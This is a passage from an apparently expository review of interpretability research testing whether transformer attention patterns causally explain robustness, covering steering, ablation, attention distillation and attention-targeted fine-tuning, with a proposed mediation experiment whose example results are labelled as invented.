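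With the bias off, the ratio was 2.759, so the model already preferred the relevant concepts and the method had added nothing. The learned bias averaged 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. The bias changed no answers, and it altered the scores for the next word by at most 0.006 in a typical question, while the smallest gap between the two most likely words was 0.93.

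This does not show that attention has no effect on answers, because the method barely changed attention. The researchers then multiplied the bias:

| Bias multiplied by | Answers changed, out of 200 | Answer score (F1) | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.188 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.758 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.648 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.257 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.445 |

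The larger biases changed many answers, mostly for the worse, so attention does affect what this model writes. But no bias increased the preference for relevant concepts. The experiment therefore shows that a poorly targeted bias can make answers worse, but not whether a well-targeted one would improve them.

### Transplanted attention

*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that produce latent tokens, internal vectors that do not stand for words, before answering questions about images. In several of these models, attention to the image is more concentrated while the model produces latent tokens than while it produces the answer. Perhaps the latent tokens help because they make the model focus its attention on part of the image.

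To test this, the researchers chose questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and wrongly without them. They removed the latent tokens and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image while it answered, keeping the total attention to the image the same. They made this change in the layers where the difference in concentration had been greatest. They compared the attention pattern from the latent tokens, an equally concentrated pattern at random locations, and an ideal pattern on the part of the image the question was about.

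| Model | Questions | Transplanted pattern | Random locations | Ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The percentages are the shares of these questions that the model now answered correctly. Transplanting attention clearly had a causal effect. But the transplanted pattern outperformed random locations by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and all three differences were compatible with zero. So the specific locations the model attended to may have contributed little.

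Chance could explain much of the random patterns' success, because the researchers selected questions that the model got wrong without latent tokens. On a question with four options, a disturbance that made the model pick one of the other three at random would fix a third of its errors. The random patterns fixed 33% to 42%. The ideal pattern did 16 to 23 percentage points better than the random patterns, which is stronger evidence that it matters where the model attends. It still left 40% to 51% of the questions unsolved, so attention at answer time accounts for only part of what the latent tokens contribute.

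### Two copying tasks and two training orders

Steering and transplants can show that attention can change an answer. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, ask whether a model needs its attention, and how this affects later fine-tuning. They trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a five-symbol string and copying the last. Each sequence contains four solved examples followed by a new string, and the model can identify the task only from the examples.

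The researchers trained 100 models on a balanced mixture, with each task making up half of the data throughout. They trained another 100 on an imbalanced mixture that began with 90% copy-last sequences and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 imbalanced models learned to solve new sequences of both kinds. Only 22 of the balanced models reached 90% accuracy on both, and most of the others seem to have memorised the training sequences.

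The researchers then replaced the output of the whole second attention layer with its average. Of the balanced models, they included only those that had generalised.

| Training order | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

The balanced models needed this layer for both tasks. Their scores are close to what a model would get if it could still copy one end of the string but could no longer select the correct end. The imbalanced models needed the layer for copy-first but apparently not for copy-last.

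A model that always copied the last symbol would also do well on copy-last, so the score of 99.1% does not prove that the imbalanced models still recognised the task. Activation patching gives better evidence of separate routes. The researchers changed the example labels to indicate the other task, then restored one internal component from the original run. In the balanced models, restoring the input to the second layer's keys fully recovered performance on both tasks. In the imbalanced models, this patch worked mainly for copy-first, while copy-last depended mostly on the second layer's MLP.

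### Consequences for fine-tuning

The difference affected how narrowly fine-tuning could change a model. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned each successful model to produce a refusal token on one task and keep doing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Both groups learned to refuse, but early in fine-tuning the balanced models often also refused the task they were meant to keep, while the imbalanced models rarely did. This happened whichever task the researchers suppressed.

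Patching the fine-tuned models suggested a reason. The refusal depended largely on the same components that had handled the task before fine-tuning. In the balanced models, both tasks used the second attention layer, so training them to refuse one task also affected the other. Across a range of training settings, models with more specialised components tended to make fewer mistaken refusals.

This is unusually relevant to forecasting because an experiment on the model before fine-tuning gave information about how the fine-tuning would generalise. But the information came from ablation and patching. An attention map could show what the second layer attended to without showing that both tasks depended on it. The models were also very small, and each had learned only two tasks.

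### Cutting attention to the condition of a rule

In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues ran a direct attention knockout on fine-tuned models. The models learned an artificial language of short personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Sentences that broke the rules made up 40% of the pretraining data throughout in the balanced order, while their share rose from 5% to 80% in the imbalanced order. The researchers then fine-tuned 20 models from each order on sentences that obeyed every rule.

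When the fine-tuned models wrote freely, both kinds almost never broke a rule. The researchers then gave them prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, such as a profile of Bob that ended just before his job. On these prompts, the balanced models gave more probability to rule-breaking answers than the other models did, a difference that ordinary samples did not show.

Consistent with this, the last token of the prompt attended more to the condition, here "Bob", in the first layer of the imbalanced models than in the first layer of the balanced ones. The researchers cut this link in one layer at a time and rescaled the remaining attention weights. Cutting it in the first layer made both kinds of model more likely to break the rule, especially the imbalanced ones. Cuts in later layers had progressively less effect, and the sentences stayed grammatical.

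In another test that supports this account, the researchers copied the first attention layer's output at the last token from a prompt that triggered a rule into one that did not. The model became more likely to give the answer the rule required. The first layer's output therefore carried enough information to shift the prediction, and the knockout shows that the model normally relied on that layer's link to the condition.

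In this study, higher attention to the deciding token was associated with better rule-following, and removing that attention made rule-following worse. This is among the best evidence that an attention measure can track something a fine-tuned model uses. But the study compares only two training orders, and its targeted prompts tested rules the models had already learned, so it does not establish that first-layer attention would predict how a model handles a new rule or a reworded instruction.

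### Induction heads on unfamiliar prompts

In an earlier study, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested whether models need induction heads to handle unfamiliar prompts. They identified these heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, then removed the 50 strongest from each of several pretrained models by setting their attention weights to zero. This removes each head's whole output, unlike a knockout with rescaling.

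In one task, the models had to sort objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing a few examples. For the out-of-distribution version, Song and colleagues replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols, so the models had to infer what each symbol meant. Removing the induction heads had little effect on ordinary prompts but caused a large drop in accuracy on the symbolic ones. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. They suggest that models can use remembered facts on ordinary prompts but need induction heads to work out new symbols.

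Results on school mathematics problems are less clear. The researchers compared GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, with variants of 12 of its problems that used random numbers and symbols for names. The table gives accuracy after they removed 150 heads.

| Model and problems | No heads removed | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, standard | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
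| Llama 3 70B, symbolic | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 70B, standard | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B, symbolic | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Llama 3 shows the expected contrast, but Llama 2 relied on the induction heads for both kinds of problem. With 250 heads removed, Llama 3 also fell on both, to 0.51. The size of an ablation can therefore determine whether a component seems to matter only on unfamiliar data.

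These results link an attention pattern to out-of-distribution behaviour more directly than most. The researchers chose the heads for their attention on random sequences, and those heads also mattered for quite different prompts. But the experiment shows only that a given model needs its induction heads. Using them as a diagnostic would also require evidence that models with stronger induction heads generalise better.

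### Compensation after an ablation

The redundancy that Kadem and Zheng describe is one reason an ablation can fail to change behaviour. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, since they compute their outputs from vectors that the ablation has altered.

Suppose a model answers in French when its internal evidence for French exceeds 0.5, and two heads each contribute 0.8. Removing either head halves the total to 0.8, but the model still answers in French. If the remaining head then increases its contribution to 1.5, the total nearly returns to its original 1.6. Measuring the answer's probability as well as the answer itself would help reveal the removed head's contribution in the first case, but much less in the second.

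In the copying experiment, an ablation failed to reveal a secondary route. Removing the second attention layer left copy-last accuracy at 99.1% in the imbalanced models, which on its own would suggest that the task did not use that layer. Yet patching the input to that layer's keys partly restored copy-last answers, so Bruijns and colleagues describe attention as a secondary route for the task. Accuracy stayed high without the layer because the main route ran through the MLP.

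Knockouts of instruction attention are especially prone to this problem, because cutting the link from the last token to the instruction leaves intact any copies of the instruction's information that earlier layers have made in later tokens. Cutting the links from every later token in every layer would prevent this copying, but it would be much the same as deleting the instruction. The result would show that the instruction matters, but not which attention carries its information. Cutting links in selected groups of layers, then patching the same layers, is more informative.

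### Attention patterns that a model never produces

An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Forcing an attention pattern can create internal vectors that never occurred in training, and the output may then change because the model is malfunctioning. SpotLight produced incoherent text in one example with an extreme target, and the concept-graph bias made answers worse once it was about as large as the attention scores. Neither result shows that the model normally depends on a finely balanced attention pattern.

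Guo and colleagues give an example, although they edited tokens rather than attention. In their models, two special markers enclose the latent tokens. When the researchers replaced these markers' vectors with zeros, one model's accuracy fell by 58.5 percentage points, and it produced latent tokens without stopping. Removing the markers and latent tokens lowered accuracy by only about 9 points. Most of the damage therefore came from leaving the corrupted markers in place rather than from losing what they contributed.

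Swapping in values from real runs reduces this risk. Guo and colleagues first replaced the contents of the latent tokens with zeros, noise or fixed vectors, and accuracy hardly changed. Because the models would never produce such contents, the researchers also swapped in contents from real runs on other questions. The models gave the other question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. Both tests suggest that the contents contain little information about the answer.

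Transplanting an attention pattern from one prompt to another requires extra care because attention weights are tied to token positions. If the instruction is 12 tokens long in one prompt and 15 in the other, the transplanted pattern will put some of its weight on the wrong words. Using prompts that differ only in one word, with the same number of tokens, avoids this problem, but the head still combines weights from one run with value vectors from another. Changing attention to random tokens by the same amount helps separate the effect of the chosen tokens from the effect of disturbing the model.

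## Changing attention through training

Steering and ablation change attention in a model whose other parts learned to work with the original pattern. Changing attention through training lets those parts adapt. It is also closer to what the firm with forty email sorters would do if it tried to make its copies robust by giving them high instruction attention. But training rarely changes attention alone, so an improvement may come from something else it changed.

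The most thorough experiments use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token.

### Copying a teacher's attention

A fine-tuned model inherits two things from pretraining: its features, meaning the information it computes for each token, and its attention patterns. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, asked whether the attention patterns alone would be enough. Their teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They transferred its attention to a student of the same design that started from random weights, in two ways:

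- In attention copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights in place of its own. It learns everything else from scratch.
- In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and the training loss includes the cross-entropy between them and the teacher's. After training, the student works without the teacher.

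On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a model trained from scratch reached 83.0% accuracy and the fine-tuned teacher reached 85.7%. Attention copy reached 85.1% and attention distillation 85.7%, so a student that took only its attention patterns from the teacher could match full fine-tuning.

Two checks support a causal reading. Li, Tian and colleagues transferred attention from an untrained network and got an accuracy of only 72.7% with copying and 76.3% with distillation, well below training from scratch, so the content of the patterns mattered. The students' internal vectors were also about as different from the fine-tuned model's as those of a model trained from scratch, which shows that the students had not simply rebuilt the teacher's features.

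The students did less well on unfamiliar images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Attention copy | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 32.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.3 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 51.9 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 38.0 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 |

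The fine-tuned and distilled models had the same in-distribution accuracy, but the distilled model's out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points lower, so it is less robust by both the ratio and the residual. Li, Tian and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features help on unfamiliar images even when they make no difference on familiar ones.

The table also shows that the distilled student achieved between 64% and 91% of fine-tuning's OOD improvement over training from scratch. Some of that gain reflects the student's higher ID accuracy, but it is still large, and it comes from a training term that acts only on attention.

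The gain depended on how well the teacher's pretraining matched the new task. On a 2017 collection of plant and animal photographs, a teacher pretrained on ImageNet reached 75.9% after fine-tuning. Its distilled student reached 69.3%, still far better than the 49.7% reached by a model trained from scratch.

### Attention that suits only some students

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Students with teachers from seven of the families did better than a model trained from scratch, but those with teachers from the other four did worse.

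The pattern was the same on unfamiliar images. On the four kinds of shifted image, the student distilled from a small DINO teacher scored 6.0 to 8.0 percentage points above the model trained from scratch, while the student distilled from a newer DINOv2 teacher of the same size scored 2.5 to 3.2 points below it.

The worst result, 5.1 points below training from scratch on ImageNet itself, came from a version of attention copy that transfers the teacher's projection matrices. Even with those matrices, a student whose internal vectors differ from the teacher's can produce different attention patterns. Distillation is therefore a cleaner test, and the same four families failed under it too.

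The cause seems to be a mismatch in architecture. DINOv2, for example, has learned scaling factors that the standard student lacks. Qin and colleagues added the teachers' missing components to the students, with random starting values, and all four failures became successes. The components did not help models trained from scratch, so they must have helped the students by making the teacher's attention usable.

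An attention pattern can therefore improve one model and harm another. Qin and colleagues also scored the teachers' attention maps on how well they located objects, but the scores did not predict which teachers would transfer successfully.

In another test, they initialised a student with only some of the teacher's weights, then trained the whole student. The teacher's MLP weights helped with all three teachers they tried. The attention weights helped with only one, adding 5.7 points compared with 11.7 for the MLP weights.

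### An almost exact copy

The student models that Li, Tian and colleagues distilled might have been less robust because they copied the teacher's attention imperfectly. Ponnock tested this by comparing training from scratch, fine-tuning and attention distillation, with three random seeds for each. The test used a model with 14 times fewer parameters and 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The student copied the teacher's attention almost exactly, with an average divergence from it of 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned models and 2.15 for the models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models started with the teacher's weights, but their attention diverged substantially from the teacher's during training.

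Yet when training stopped, the fine-tuned models were the most robust, followed by the distilled models and then those trained from scratch. Robustness neither rose nor fell consistently with closeness to a good teacher's attention, since the models that ranked in the middle on one measure ranked first on the other.

Ponnock had registered three predictions before training any of these models. The first was that distilled attention would be more "overfocused" than fine-tuned attention, a term that turned out to combine two properties. Attention is sharp if each token concentrates on a few others, and redundant if different tokens all attend to the same places. Attention can be sharp without being redundant, as when every token gives 90% of its attention to a different token, or redundant without being sharp, as when every token spreads its attention evenly. The distilled attention was both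 the sharpest and the least redundant, so the prediction was right about sharpness but wrong about redundancy.

The second prediction was that models that overfocused more would lose more accuracy on unfamiliar images. The experiment could not test this by correlation, because attention hardly varied between runs of the same condition, while robustness varied a lot, mostly due to differences in training time.

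### Training time as a confound

Training ended in every run if accuracy on familiar validation images failed to improve by at least 0.1 percentage points over 25 passes through the data. The distilled runs improved so slowly that random fluctuations largely determined when they stopped, which was after 145, 220 and 290 of the planned 300 passes.

Ponnock then repeated each distilled run without the stopping rule. The repeats matched the original runs exactly until the originals stopped, so extra training was the only difference. Robustness here is the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, and the table gives the robustness gap, which is the fine-tuned model's robustness minus the distilled model's.

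| Seed | Passes before stopping | ID accuracy when stopped | ID accuracy after 300 passes | Gap when stopped | Gap after 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 0.0575 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 220 | 86.1% | 87.9% | 0.0323 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 290 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 0.0181 | 0.0110 |

Two of the three gaps fell below 0.01, the threshold Ponnock had set in advance, and neither differed clearly from zero. The third was barely above the threshold.

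In the first seed, attention redundancy reached its final value within 24 passes and then moved by no more than 0.002. The attention maps at the stopping point and at the end were almost the same, although the model's robustness rose from 0.437 to 0.490 between those points. This is strong evidence that a model's attention pattern does not determine its robustness.

Whether the gap was ever mainly about robustness is less clear. The fine-tuned models had about 89% ID accuracy, well above that of the first two distilled models when their training stopped, and the ratio tends to favour the more accurate model. When Ponnock compared the first distilled model with an earlier version of the fine-tuned model with equal accuracy, the gap shrank from 0.0575 to 0.0237. In the second seed, the distilled model was ahead by 0.0145 in the same kind of comparison. Under the residual definition of robustness,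 both distilled models were already ahead of their fine-tuned counterparts when their training stopped. The comparison after full training is the most reliable, because ID accuracies were then within about a point of each other.

Even then, results differed across the four test sets behind the average. The fine-tuned models still scored 0.025 to 0.038 higher on hard photographs, while the distilled models scored slightly higher on art and cartoons. On images with artificial corruption such as added noise, the fully trained distilled models scored between 0.707 and 0.712, compared with 0.755 for a fine-tuned model and 0.722 for one trained from scratch. Those two comparison models had only one seed each, but the gap of more than four points to the fine-tuned model suggests that longer training did not remove every weakness.

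When images were corrupted, the distilled models' attention changed the least, with an average similarity of 0.81 between the clean and corrupted maps, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned models. Yet the distilled models' accuracy fell more, which suggests that stable attention is not a reliable sign of robustness.

Ponnock predicts that longer training would also shrink the gap that Li, Tian and colleagues found, but lacked the resources to test this on models of that size. Whether or not the prediction is right, comparing models after a fixed amount of training can be misleading. A model trained to have a certain attention pattern may learn at a different speed from an ordinary fine-tuned one, so a difference in robustness may reflect how much each has learned so far.

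### Forcing attention to be less redundant

The third registered prediction was that making the distilled attention less redundant would narrow the robustness gap. To test this, Ponnock added a penalty to the training loss. For each head, the penalty compares every token's row of attention weights with the head's average row and is larger when the rows are more alike. The experiment used four penalty strengths, with three seeds each.

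The penalty reduced redundancy as intended. At the highest strength, redundancy fell by 0.0247, just over half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models, while sharpness hardly changed. But robustness did not improve. At matched ID accuracy, its average change was between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points at every strength, and stronger penalties did not have larger effects.

This is weaker evidence against a causal role for attention than it may seem. With only three seeds, the 95% intervals around these averages extended 2.6 to 7.7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as most of the original gaps. Ponnock reasonably argues that a real effect should have grown with the strength of the penalty, but all four comparisons used the same three unpenalised runs, so an error in those runs would shift all four averages together.

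The penalty also changed attention in only one direction. Fine-tuned attention was more redundant than distilled attention, so the penalty moved the students further from the more robust fine-tuned models. By the study's main measure, the penalty hardly changed attention. Divergence from the teacher was 0.0135 with the strongest penalty and 0.017 without it, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned models. A much larger change in attention might have had an effect.

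Ponnock concludes that the student's features probably explain the missing robustness. All the results are consistent with this, but the study reached the conclusion by ruling out other explanations, without measuring the features, and it covered only one small type of model.

### Training attention to the right label

Results from language models look more favourable to attention training. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, trained models to classify a text after reading a few labelled examples in the prompt, such as "Text: Bad. Label: Negative". Their method, attention behaviour fine-tuning (ABFT), never scores the model's answer. It scores only the attention that the last token gives to the labels in the examples:

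L = A × Σ aᵢ (over wrong labels) + B × Σ (1 − aᵢ) (over correct labels),

where aᵢ is the attention weight on label i. At the start of training, A is 0.5 and B is 1. If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the only correct label and 0.3 to wrong ones, its loss is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. Shifting these weights to 0.7 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.35.

The loss applies only to heads that already attend strongly to the labels, which Cho and colleagues call induction heads. A head qualifies if the labels together receive more than k/(k + log n) of its attention, where k is the number of examples and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For four examples in a 200-token prompt, the threshold is about 43%.

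ABFT updates only the query and key matrices, so any change in a model's answers has to pass through its attention weights, which few other training experiments establish so clearly. Training on 512 prompts per dataset raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over eight datasets from 66.6% to 80.2%, and all nine models in the study improved.

More attention to the correct label may not have been enough by itself. Training adjusts the query and key matrices in every head, so heads that the loss does not score can change as well. When Cho and colleagues rewarded attention to correct labels without penalising attention to wrong ones, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 63.5%, lower than before training. When they applied the full loss to every head instead of only the induction heads, accuracy was 70.4%, so some heads seem to be more useful when they do something other than attend to correct labels.

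The task also suits attention training because the answer is nearly always one of the labels in the prompt. A head can supply it by copying the label it attends to, much as in the simplified model of Deng and colleagues. An instruction such as "answer in French" does not contain the answer, so a model has to do much more than copy it.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Cho and colleagues also compared ABFT with ordinary fine-tuning, which scores the model's answers. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on the other datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

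| Model | Before training | Ordinary, same dataset | ABFT, same dataset | Ordinary, other datasets | ABFT, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 66.0 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 15B | 72.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3, 56B | 71.0 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Both methods made the models worse on other datasets, though ABFT did less damage. Three of the four models also learned the training task less well with ABFT, which may be why they forgot less. That explanation doesn't apply to the DeepSeek model, which reached the same accuracy on the training task with both methods and still did 3.6 points better on the other datasets with ABFT.

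That result is the study's best evidence that training attention can help a model generalise, but it comes from one model and two runs. The methods may also have differed in more than the loss, because ordinary fine-tuning needed gradients at the model's output layer.

ABFT made Llama 3 8B's predictions more consistent when the prompt changed. It raised the share of predictions that agreed with the model's most common answer from 86.9% to 90.3% when Cho and colleagues reworded the prompt template, and from 77.0% to 92.0% when they changed the examples. This is close to the robustness a developer would want, but the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts might have done as well.

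Ordinary fine-tuning also moved attention towards the correct labels, although it was not designed to. In GPT-2 XL, the attention maps looked similar after both kinds of training. Cho and colleagues tested generalisation on other models, so it is unknown whether the two versions of GPT-2 XL would have performed differently on new datasets. If they had, the difference would have been hard to predict from the attention maps.

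### Training attention to system instructions

Developers often give a model a system instruction, such as "always respond in French", that should take priority over the user's requests. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget the Enjoin*, trained models to attend more to this instruction. Their method, FocalLoRA, first finds the heads whose attention changes most when the system and user instructions conflict. It then trains low-rank adapters on those heads, with a loss that shifts attention towards the system instruction. In Llama-8B, tuning 0.0188% of the parameters (about 1.5 million) raised compliance with system instructions by 35.52%.

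Shi and colleagues adapt only the query and key matrices of the chosen heads, so the effect must come through the attention weights, as with ABFT. But the adapters could improve compliance in ways other than raising attention to the system instruction, for example by reducing attention to a few distracting words in the user's message.

Training the same adapters on the same heads with an ordinary loss on compliant answers would help to separate these explanations. If the resulting model became just as compliant without attending more to the system instruction, compliance would not require the extra attention. Training an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the choice of heads mattered.

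A model can also become more compliant without generalising better. It may follow the system instruction more often because it neglects the user, as happened when researchers steered attention too strongly. The gain would count as robustness only if it extended to kinds of instruction that the training did not cover, without making the answers less useful.

Training aimed at attention heads can also change other behaviour, such as how much a model writes. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes adapters for 32 heads linked to mentioning objects that are not in the picture. The training favours human-written captions over the model's own faulty ones. Because the human captions are shorter, the training also shortens the model's descriptions, which leaves fewer chances to mention a missing object.

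These adapters change the value matrices as well as the query and key matrices, so the model's output could improve even if its attention patterns stayed the same. An experiment could rule this out by leaving the value matrices unchanged, and could control for length by comparing descriptions of equal length.

### Choosing training data by attention

Attention can also help a developer select training data. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that many chat models attended less to the user's text and were worse at retrieving a sentence from a long text when the prompt included the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns. They suspected that chat datasets contain too few examples whose answers depend on what the user supplied.

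To find such examples, the researchers ran a small fine-tuned model over three datasets. For each token of an answer, they recorded the largest share of attention that any head in a middle layer gave to the user's text, and then averaged these shares over the answer. If the average was above 0.6, as it was for between 10% and 18% of the messages, they added a special token to the end of the user's message. They then fine-tuned models in the ordinary way, with no attention term in the loss, and added the token to every test prompt.

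They did this for nine combinations of model and dataset. The average score on four reading and retrieval tasks rose every time, by between 0.2 and 9.7 percentage points, with a median of 1.3. The largest gain was in Llama 2 7B trained on the ShareGPT dataset, where retrieval rose from 34% to 70%. The same model's score for general answer quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

Wang and colleagues report that the models learn to attend more to the user's text when the token is present. This extra attention may be a by-product, because training teaches a model that the token means "answer as in these examples", and the chosen examples may have much else in common. The researchers acknowledge that the token could carry other features of the examples' style.

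Length is one likely candidate, because long messages tend to receive a larger share of attention than short ones, so the 0.6 threshold probably favours them. Adding the token to the same number of examples chosen by length, or at random, would show whether selecting by attention was necessary. The main comparison, with models trained without the token, cannot show this.

The method does show that attention can help identify useful data. Examples selected by measuring attention in a 1.1-billion-parameter model helped models with up to 8 billion parameters.

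### Keeping only the changes to attention layers

In *TAIA*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a whole model and then restored the original MLPs, keeping only the changes to the attention layers. They reasoned that fine-tuning on unsuitable data can damage the pretrained knowledge stored in the MLPs.

Restoring the original MLPs after fine-tuning often helped on tasks unlike the training data. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 on a large collection of worked reasoning lowered its average score on seven tests from 47.1% to 33.9%, and restoring the MLPs raised it to 48.6%. When Jiang and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using low-rank adapters, restoring the MLPs raised the score from 33.7% to 41.3%, still below the original model's score.

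The study includes controls on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to test whether changes to attention generalise while changes to MLPs do not, as these results might suggest. The table gives average accuracy on six tests, in percent.

| Version of the model | Medical training data | Mathematical training data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Trained everything, kept all changes | 33.4 | 40.6 |
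| Trained everything, kept attention changes | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Trained everything, kept MLP changes | 39.1 | 43.1 |
| Trained attention layers only | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| Trained MLPs only | 33.9 | 38.9 |

Keeping only the MLP changes was also better than keeping all the changes. With medical data, it gave about half of the improvement that came from keeping only the attention changes, and with mathematical data about two thirds. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from undoing part of the fine-tuning, regardless of which part. Keeping only the attention changes still scored 5.3 points higher than keeping only the MLP changes with medical data and 1.2 points higher with mathematical data, which is some evidence that the attention changes generalise better.

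That advantage may have little to do with attention patterns, because Jiang and colleagues also kept the changes to the value and output matrices. Keeping only the changes to the query and key matrices would test whether the patterns caused the advantage.

The model did much worse when the researchers trained only the attention layers than when they also trained MLPs that they later restored. The same attention layers can evidently learn solutions that generalise better or worse, depending on what else is trained with them.

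Restoring the MLPs had its most striking effect on safety. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 84.6% of the time. Restoring the original MLPs cut that rate to 8.3%. Most of the safety failure therefore depended on changes outside the attention layers, which a developer inspecting only those layers would not have examined.

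## An experiment to test whether attention to instructions causes robustness

In the Sokoban experiments, models trained on varied prompts followed new instructions that models trained on one fixed prompt ignored. Nobody measured attention in those models, so it is unclear whether varied prompts work by changing attention. Researchers could find out by training models both ways and then exchanging their attention patterns. The design below is a proposal that combines published methods, and its worked example uses invented results.

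### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug. The natural direct effect is how much recovery would differ from recovery without the drug if patients took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is how much it would differ from the same baseline if patients went without the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

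Researchers can run a language model on the same sentence with and without an intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, with attention heads as mediators. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The treatment changed "she" to "he". To measure the indirect effect, meaning the part of the treatment's effect that passes through a head, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it had computed for "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 heads this way had as much effect as changing all 144.

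In the proposed experiment, the treatment is training on varied prompts, the mediator is attention and the outcome is accuracy under new instructions. Let Y(t, a) be the accuracy of a model with training t and attention patterns from a model with training a, where F stands for a fixed prompt and V for varied prompts. Then

total effect = Y(V, V) − Y(F, F),

natural direct effect = Y(V, F) − Y(F, F),

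natural indirect effect = Y(F, V) − Y(F, F).

### The protocol

1. Train many pairs of copies of one pretrained model on Sokoban. Both copies in a pair start from the same values and see the same puzzles in the same order. One copy always sees the same four move names, and the other sees new, randomly chosen names each time.
2. Test every copy on familiar prompts and on prompts that rename the moves as letters, numbers or symbols. Each name should be a single token, so that the whole answer is one token.
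3. Give both copies in a pair the same test prompt, and record the attention pattern of every head in each.
4. Forward swap: run the fixed-prompt copy again with the varied-prompt copy's attention patterns, and score its answer.
5. Reverse swap: run the varied-prompt copy with the fixed-prompt copy's patterns.

Both copies read identical tokens, so every attention weight applies to the right word. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which two models receive the same input and one supplies internal values to the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study models that track which object is in which box. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic had raised its accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the original improved its performance, so the models' internal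 vectors were still similar enough for a swap to work. *Reversed Attention* (2024) is a precedent for overwriting attention maps while a model runs.

Swapping whole patterns tests the effect of attention in general, so a narrower swap would change only the instruction's total share. If the instruction has 10% of a head's attention in one copy and 30% in the other, the researchers would triple the weights on the instruction and multiply the rest by 0.7/0.9. If swapping the whole pattern restores accuracy and the narrower swap does not, then accuracy depends on which words the head attends to, and the instruction's total share is a poor diagnostic.

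### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these averages:

| Training | Source of attention patterns | Accuracy under new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Fixed-prompt copy | 10% |
| Fixed prompt | Varied-prompt copy | 22% |
| Varied prompts | Fixed-prompt copy | 43% |
| Varied prompts | Varied-prompt copy | 70% |

The total effect of varied prompts is 60 percentage points. The forward swap raises accuracy from 10% to 22%, so 12 of the 60 points, or 20%, pass through attention. But the reverse swap lowers accuracy from 70% to 43%, a loss of 27 points, which suggests that attention accounts for 45% of the total effect.

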